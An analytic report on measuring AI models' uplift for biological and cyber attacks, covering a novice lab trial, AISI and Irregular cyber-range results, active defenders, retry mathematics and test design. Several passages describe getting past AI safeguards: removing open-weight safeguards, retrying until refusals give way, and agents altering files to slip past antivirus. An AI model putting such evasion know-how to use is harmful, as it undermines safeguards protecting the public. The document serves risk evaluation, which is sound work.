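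*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone on tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. All of them had internet access, and half also had leading AI models with their safety filters off.

| Outcome | With AI (%) | Internet only (%) |
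|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7 | 62.5 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below the bottom of the range for the question-based tests.

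The two ratios aren't strictly comparable. If 55.3% of people can grow cells without AI, even perfect help could make success at most 1.8 times as likely, while low scores on hard questions leave room for a fourfold rise. The main result is also imprecise because only nine people completed the core sequence, and the trial would have needed around 300 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably. Still, the contrast is good evidence that AI helped novices much less in the laboratory than with written questions.

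The models may not have lost any skill. The novices had to work with their hands, identify the right materials and ask useful questions, and they often couldn't get accurate answers on the more specialized tasks. Even in the question-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, estimates of AI's helpfulness fell among people who had it and rose among people who didn't.

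A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, so some of them might have finished with more time. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills, or how much a late-2026 model would help anyone.

### Cyberattacks on simulated and real systems

In cybersecurity, a model can do all the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI cautioned that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed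 against a well-defended system, because its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize actions that would set off alarms.

AISI has since built a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve successes in a row don't prove near-certainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve them about one time in 20. (The five hours in the headline can't be typical, since the median run took 15.4.)

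*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions from AISI's technical report that made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. Software on the machines guarded against attacks automatically, but no human or AI security team responded to them. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A setup error also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.

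Other conditions made the test harder. AISI planted no weakness for the models to find and gave them only an objective. The network also had no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA tested two infrastructure organizations with mock attacks, its team got into one through unchanged default passwords and deceptive emails to staff, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). A poorly maintained real network with no working alarms might be an easier target than Zero Energy.

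The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, tests models on real phones, databases and other systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
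| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty predictions were evidently rough. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the target systems keep their normal defenses where the test environment allows it. Exceptions include a browser that ran without the barrier that normally isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

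Irregular didn't test Astra on easier versions of the 140 challenges it failed, so those failures don't show a drop in performance. The challenges may simply be difficult. Astra's results on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, come closer to measuring a drop. It reportedly scored 100% on the original test but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but Astra may also have read about the older ones in training. In that case, the original test overstated its skill even under ideal conditions.

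### Tests with active defenders

A few ranges do include an opponent. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on eight simulated company networks, some of which have antivirus software, decoy services that raise an alarm, or an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks.

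The defenses had mixed effects. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could often change the file and carry on. They were apparently weakest at avoiding detection. They repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs, which could expose them in a real attack.

The main results don't compare the same network with and without a defender, so they don't measure how much a defender lowers performance. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), in which AI agents imitate known hacking groups, doesn't measure this either, because every experiment includes an active AI defender. This makes the attacks more realistic but leaves no undefended runs for comparison. The effect of an active defender, the condition most likely to support the skeptics' argument, is therefore one of the hardest to measure.

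### What attackers can remove

Attackers can avoid many of the conditions that lower performance in ordinary use.

| Condition | What an attacker can change | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Long input | Start new conversations and keep notes | Work that needs many details at once |
| Distractors | Trim the material given to the model | Irrelevant machines and files in the target's network |
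| Reduced precision | Run the model at full precision | The cost of the hardware |
| Failing tools | Test and repair their own tools | Faults in the target's systems |
| Opponents | Choose a poorly defended target | Whatever defenders that target has |

The last column contains real obstacles. In the networks built by Liu and colleagues, 113 of 156 machines were decoys that played no part in the intended attack, and agents wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness. An attacker can't remove decoys from someone else's network the way a user can delete meeting minutes from a prompt.

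Attackers have the most control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, run the models without monitoring, and keep using a version that works well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models can also cost less to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

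The company that runs a closed commercial model controls its numerical precision, software and safeguards, and can ban users. An attacker may not know when a fault has degraded the model. The claim that attackers can't remove the degrading conditions is therefore more plausible for the strongest closed models than for open ones. It is also more plausible for novices than for experts, because a novice who doesn't recognize a poor answer can't fix the prompt that produced it.

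### What repeated tries can recover

Suppose that an ideal test finds a success rate of 60%, and that real conditions lower it to 30%. An attacker who can make five independent tries still succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 ≈ 83%

Under ideal conditions, the attacker's overall chance of success would be 99%. Halving the success rate of each try lowers that chance by only about a sixth.

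But attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7% over three attempts in AgentCyberRange. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would have completed 68% of the tasks at least once, but it completed 43.9%. Repetition still helped, sometimes because the model changed its approach. In one attempt it used a standard hacking program and failed, and in another it wrote its own attack and succeeded.

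This correlation protects a particular target better than it protects targets in general. If the model fails every time against one company's network, an attacker who wants that company's secrets can't use the model to get them, but a criminal who only wants money can move on to another company.

Getting caught limits repetition more directly. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds, and *c* the chance that a failed try exposes the attacker and ends the attack. Each try then has three possible results. It succeeds with probability *p*, ends the attack with probability (1 − *p*) × *c*, or leaves the attacker free to try again. If the attacker keeps going until one of the first two happens, the chance of eventual success is

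*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

With *p* at 30% and *c* at 50%, this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46%. With *p* at 60%, it is 75%.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack (%) | Eventual success, 60% per try (%) | Eventual success, 30% per try (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 50 | 75 | 46 |
| 100 | 60 | 30 |

Harder conditions only delay the attacker if failures have no consequences, but the full 30-point drop remains if every failure ends the attack. A test under ideal conditions therefore overstates the danger most when the target has alert defenders.

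Defenders' responses vary widely. CISA's team used the same methods against both organizations in its exercise. According to IntelFusions, staff at one took the affected machines offline in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. In the formula, *c* might be high for the first organization and near zero for the second. Even these values may overstate how well the defenders did, because detecting an intruder doesn't always end an attack, at least in an exercise. CISA's team went on to take over the central Windows network at both organizations.

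In biology, the limit is more likely to be time and materials. Hong and colleagues let their 153 participants attempt each task as many times as they liked, but only 9 finished the core sequence in eight weeks. A group with a year and a private laboratory would have more chances, but each attempt would still take more time and materials than restarting a program.

### Whether stronger models outgrow hard conditions

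Models have made quick progress on harder ranges. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that about a month after AISI's first results for Mythos Preview, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement from 3 in 10 could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

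Zero Energy is stronger evidence, because none of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs succeeded and all of GPT-6 Astra's did. Zorz reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. More generally, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at keeping track of earlier requirements as a task changes, which long tasks make difficult.

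Evasion is the main exception. In Irregular's set of 22 short challenges, GPT-6 Astra's average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and using software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. With so few challenges and only two models, this pattern may not hold, but it fits what Liu and colleagues observed in older models, which could break into systems but generated a lot of detectable activity.

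Active defenders are also the one condition that may get harder as models improve, since defenders can use the same models. Once a model has learned to ignore irrelevant text, that problem is solved for good, but the security software it can evade this year may be better next year. On present evidence, stronger models do outgrow the difficulty of complicated networks and long attacks, but whether they will outgrow the difficulty of alert opponents is still open.

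### Tests that understate danger

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and budgets to bring out a model's best performance. If elicitation is weak, a test can understate the model's dangerous capabilities even in the clean condition.

Budgets are the simplest example. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expects a larger budget would have raised its score. Liu and colleagues stopped each task after two hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, though the networks and models differed. AISI also didn't tune its setup to each open-weight model, which it thinks probably understated their capability slightly.

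Help from people also matters. When Liu and colleagues told the agents which weaknesses the networks contained, GPT-5.5's average rose from 31.7% to 46.3%, slightly above its score when only the best of three unaided attempts counted. A skilled attacker could supply some of this information. AISI didn't measure how much its models could help a human attacker, and it acknowledges that human guidance, better supporting software or more money might have improved the results.

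Errors in the two directions don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a poorly designed test finds a success rate of 40%, although an expert could get 70% from the same model in the same clean condition. Real conditions then lower the expert's success rate by 20 points, to 50%, as the skeptics would expect. The test still understated the danger by 10 points. A tester who had subtracted 20 points to allow for real conditions would have predicted 20%.

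Any test gives only a lower bound on capability, so a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. This matters when a company has to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cybersecurity rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. A model that fails a short test with basic tools might still meet the threshold, though success against an undefended network wouldn't establish that it does, because the threshold refers to hardened targets.

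### Whether caution declines before skill

So far, harder conditions have seemed to help the defender by lowering the model's skill, but they may also change how often the model refuses. For a model with working safeguards, the chance that a harmful request succeeds is roughly the chance that the model accepts it times the chance that it then does the task correctly.

Suppose a model in the clean condition refuses 90% of harmful requests and succeeds at 60% of the rest, so 6% of requests lead to harm (0.10 × 0.60). If another condition lowers the refusal rate to 70% and the success rate to 45%, the share that leads to harm rises to 13.5% (0.30 × 0.45). The model is less skilled but more dangerous, because it accepts three times as many harmful requests while its success rate falls by only a quarter. If the refusal rate had stayed at 90%, the share would have fallen to 4.5%.

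A model's caution may change without a similar change in its skill. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that rounding can make a model more prone to stereotypes while barely changing its knowledge score, though stereotyping isn't the same as accepting a dangerous request. A confused model might also become more cautious, like the Claude models that declined to answer in Chroma's tests.

Newer safeguards are harder to defeat. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get around them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra is more robust in longer interactions. But these results compare two models, so they don't show whether one model's refusals decline faster than its skill when its conditions get worse.

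Most tests of dangerous skills leave out refusals, so they can't answer that question. AISI switched off the safeguards for Zero Energy. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. Both choices make sense for measuring capability, but someone using the ordinary version of the model would have met those refusals.

Retrying can also get past refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but a small number of repeat attempts overcame this. When someone runs a model privately, a refusal barely slows them down and alerts nobody. Safeguards may also be weaker in practice than a refusal rate suggests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards, although the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier.

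### The best case and the expected case

A better test would report two success rates. The best case, which estimates capability, is the highest rate that testers can reach with good tools, generous budgets, expert help and no safeguards. The expected case is the rate for a specified attacker against a specified target, with the obstacles that this attacker couldn't remove.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, draws a similar distinction. Its 544 questions are easy for people but come from a set that at least one model had answered incorrectly. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on one try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. The paper concludes that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform and conceal how poorly it sometimes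 does.

Whether the ceiling or the floor matters more depends on what happens when the attacker fails. An attacker who can fail a hundred times unnoticed needs only one success, so the ceiling is the better guide, but the floor matters more if the attacker will lose access after the first mistake and therefore needs reliability. The floor also varies by skill. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. That could matter in a laboratory, where 60% of the AI users studied by Hong and colleagues uploaded images for analysis.

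Some studies already report part of this range. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at a set of long attack scenarios, but completed 9 of the 10 at least once. Readers need both figures to see that the model could complete nearly every scenario but often failed.

For the expected case, testers would need to add consequences when the agent is noticed. They could run the same network with and without an active defender, and end a run when the defender catches the agent. Irregular lists penalties for triggering alerts as a possible addition to FrontierCyber, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI was building tests with active defenses. The equivalent in biology is a laboratory trial that includes people with some training who know how to get good answers from a model.

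### Crossing the conditions

Most studies change one condition at a time, but real attackers meet several at once. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time in the clean condition, 55% with a long input and 50% with failing tools. If the two drops added up, it would succeed 45% of the time with both. It might succeed only 25% of the time, because it has to notice a faulty tool result among thousands of lines of text. Mekala and colleagues found one such interaction, in which 4-bit rounding did more harm as inputs got longer.

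With five conditions that can each be on or off, there are 2^5, or 32, combinations. Testing all of them sounds extravagant, but it can take fewer runs than testing one condition at a time. The number of runs needed in each group to detect a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists. Assuming the runs are independent and unpaired, a tester needs about 1,500 runs per condition to detect a fall from 60% to 55%, but only about 40 per condition to detect a fall from 60% to 30%.

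Testing the clean condition and five separate changes would therefore take about 9,000 runs. Running each of the 32 combinations of changes 96 times would take only 3,072, because every run can be used in all five comparisons. Each change would be present in half the runs and absent in the other half, giving 1,536 runs on each side of every comparison.

This design measures a condition's average effect across all combinations of the other conditions, which may differ from its effect on an otherwise clean prompt. Detecting that two conditions compound each other by 5 points would take about four times as many runs as detecting a 5-point average effect. If several conditions together push the success rate close to zero, a floor effect will hide the harm done by any other condition.

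Cost limits how many long attacks testers can run. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, comparing two groups of 1,530 runs would cost about $514,000, while comparing two groups of 40 would cost about $13,000. Testers could use long attacks to detect large drops and shorter tasks to detect small drops.

For the expected case, a few runs on each of many different networks would be more informative than many runs on one. After 1,500 attempts at Zero Energy, AISI would know the success rate there very precisely, but it would have tested only one small company with no cloud services and no staff. Testing more networks would be especially informative if their defenders differed as much as those of the two organizations that CISA's team attacked.
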